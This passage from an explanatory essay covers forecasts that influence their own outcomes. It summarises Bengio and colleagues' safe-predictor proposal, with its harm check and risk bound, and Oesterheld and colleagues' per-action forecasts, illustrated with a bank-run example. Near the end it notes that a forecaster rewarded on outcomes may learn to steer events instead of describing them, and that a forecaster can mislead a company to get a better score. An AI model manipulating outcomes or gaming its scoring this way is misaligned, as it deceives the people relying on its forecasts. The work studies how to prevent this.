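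Bengio and colleagues treat a published answer as an action with consequences. The predictor must be able to estimate the chance of an event if the system announces 5%, 90%, or nothing. Ordinary program code around the predictor then looks for an announcement q that equals f(q), the predicted chance of the event given that announcement. If there are several, the code chooses by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can choose the announcement that comes closest to meeting the condition.

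A further check withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with saying nothing. If the chance of a run is 10% without an announcement, announcing 90% raises the log-odds by 4.4, while announcing 5% lowers them. A system with a strict limit would therefore publish 5% rather than 90%. Both answers are calibrated, so the choice between them depends on the rule about harm, which anyone can see.

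Bengio and colleagues prove two main results. One is that the Bayesian posterior has a property they call consequence-invariance. A predictor has this property if it gives matching answers before and after we swap future outcomes in a way that leaves the past and the starting beliefs unchanged, for example by exchanging heads and tails in future coin tosses.

They illustrate why it matters with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of going up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore calibrated, and a forecaster could push the number towards almost any target. By announcing 75% each time, she would move it up by an average of 50 over 100 steps. Consequence-invariance rules out a forecaster who pushes the number towards a target such as 40 from both sides, because she would have to treat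 40 and −40 differently. It doesn't rule out pushing towards zero, because the swap leaves zero where it is.

The other result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a chosen limit despite the check on its answers:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by their training loss and define R as the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

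The proof is short, and its result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward that coordination. They can't compute either number in practice, and they present the claim that R is small as a conjecture. They also assume that training gets close to the posterior, that the predictor interprets statements as people intend them, and that the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. If the data contain no sign that an announcement could start a bank run, even a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will miss that danger.

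The design is still largely a specification. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the process that separates facts from claims, but they do not give a finished algorithm, and they leave empirical tests to future work. The paper does not show how well calibrated such a predictor would be, particularly about the effects of its own announcements. To help the predictor learn about those effects, they suggest adding small experiments to the data in which forecasts influence outcomes. It is an open question whether a predictor could learn from such experiments how a real bank's depositors would react.

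### A forecast for each possible action

A forecaster can give a separate forecast for every action that someone might take. For example, a hospital score can show a patient's risk with and without treatment, and a regulator could see the chance of a bank run if she stays silent, publishes a reassuring figure, or lends the bank money. Estimating the chance of an event under each possible announcement is a special case of this approach.

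Anyone who has these forecasts can also answer the other two questions. The counterfactual oracle reports the forecast for staying silent, and an announced probability is calibrated if it equals the chance of the event once it has been announced.

A decision-maker can take only one of the actions being considered, so only the forecast for that action can be checked against an outcome. Suppose a company can launch a product in two ways, with chances of success of 60% and 10%. It asks a forecaster for the chance of each, chooses the plan with the higher forecast, and scores only that forecast. If she is honest, the company chooses the better plan and her expected Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. If she says that the better plan has no chance but honestly forecasts 10% for the worse one, the company chooses the worse plan, her expected score improves to 0.09, and her false forecast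 is never tested.

Oesterheld and colleagues trace this problem to work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in 2010. One solution, which they credit to Yiling Chen and colleagues, is for the decision maker to choose at random to some extent. Suppose the company takes the plan with the lower forecast 1% of the time, and divides each score by the probability of the plan it took. The expected total is then

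0.99 × (score of usual plan / 0.99) + 0.01 × (score of other plan / 0.01),

which is the sum of the two expected Brier scores. That sum doesn't depend on which plan the company usually takes, so the forecaster does best by being honest about both.

As with the oracle, checking the forecasts takes longer when the random choices are rarer. Random choices are also more harmful than withheld answers, because the company must carry out a plan that will probably fail. A hospital can't withhold a treatment known to work from 1% of its patients just to score forecasts, so it has to rely on past trials or on the assumptions described in the section on hospital scores.

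### Which target suits which decision

We can use the regulator's problem to compare the three targets. Suppose a bank run would cost 100, and a loan to the bank would cost 6 and prevent a run. Without a loan, the chance of a run is 10% if she announces nothing and 5% if she announces 5%.

| What the regulator knows | What she does | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chance is 10% if nobody sees a forecast | Lends the money | 6 |
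| A forecast of 5% is calibrated once published, but she keeps it confidential | Nothing | 10 |
| The chance under each action | Publishes 5% and doesn't lend | 5 |

The forecast for an unaffected world leads the decision-maker to a reasonable decision because it correctly describes what will happen if she does nothing, though it doesn't show that publishing a forecast would be cheaper than lending. The calibrated public forecast misleads her because she treats it as private advice, when it is true only if depositors read it. With a forecast for each action, she makes the best choice.

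The ranking is different for someone who only reads the published figure. For example, a depositor whose account is too small to affect the bank would lose 8 by withdrawing her money early and 100 by leaving it there during a run, so she should withdraw if the chance of a run is above 8%. If the oracle publishes its answer of 10%, she withdraws and loses 8. But the chance after publication is only 5%, so leaving the money in the bank would have cost her 5 on average. She needs a forecast that is calibrated on what happens after publication, and has no use for a list of what would have happened had the regulator acted differently.

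The dispute over the right target is partly about who will use the forecast. Perdomo and Oesterheld and colleagues mostly have in mind people affected by the published forecast, while a doctor or regulator wants to know how her own decision would change the outcome. But users' needs don't determine what a developer should reward in training. Readers want forecasts that are calibrated after publication, yet a system rewarded for its score on the resulting outcomes may learn to make events more predictable instead of describing them accurately.

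A forecast for each action seems the best target where someone controls the action and has good evidence about the alternatives, but that evidence is often missing. If the regulator has never published a reassuring figure during a crisis, the forecast that publishing one would cut the risk to 5% is a guess. If the real risk after publishing were 15%, her average loss would be 15, and she would have done better to rely on the well-tested forecast of 10% and lend the money.
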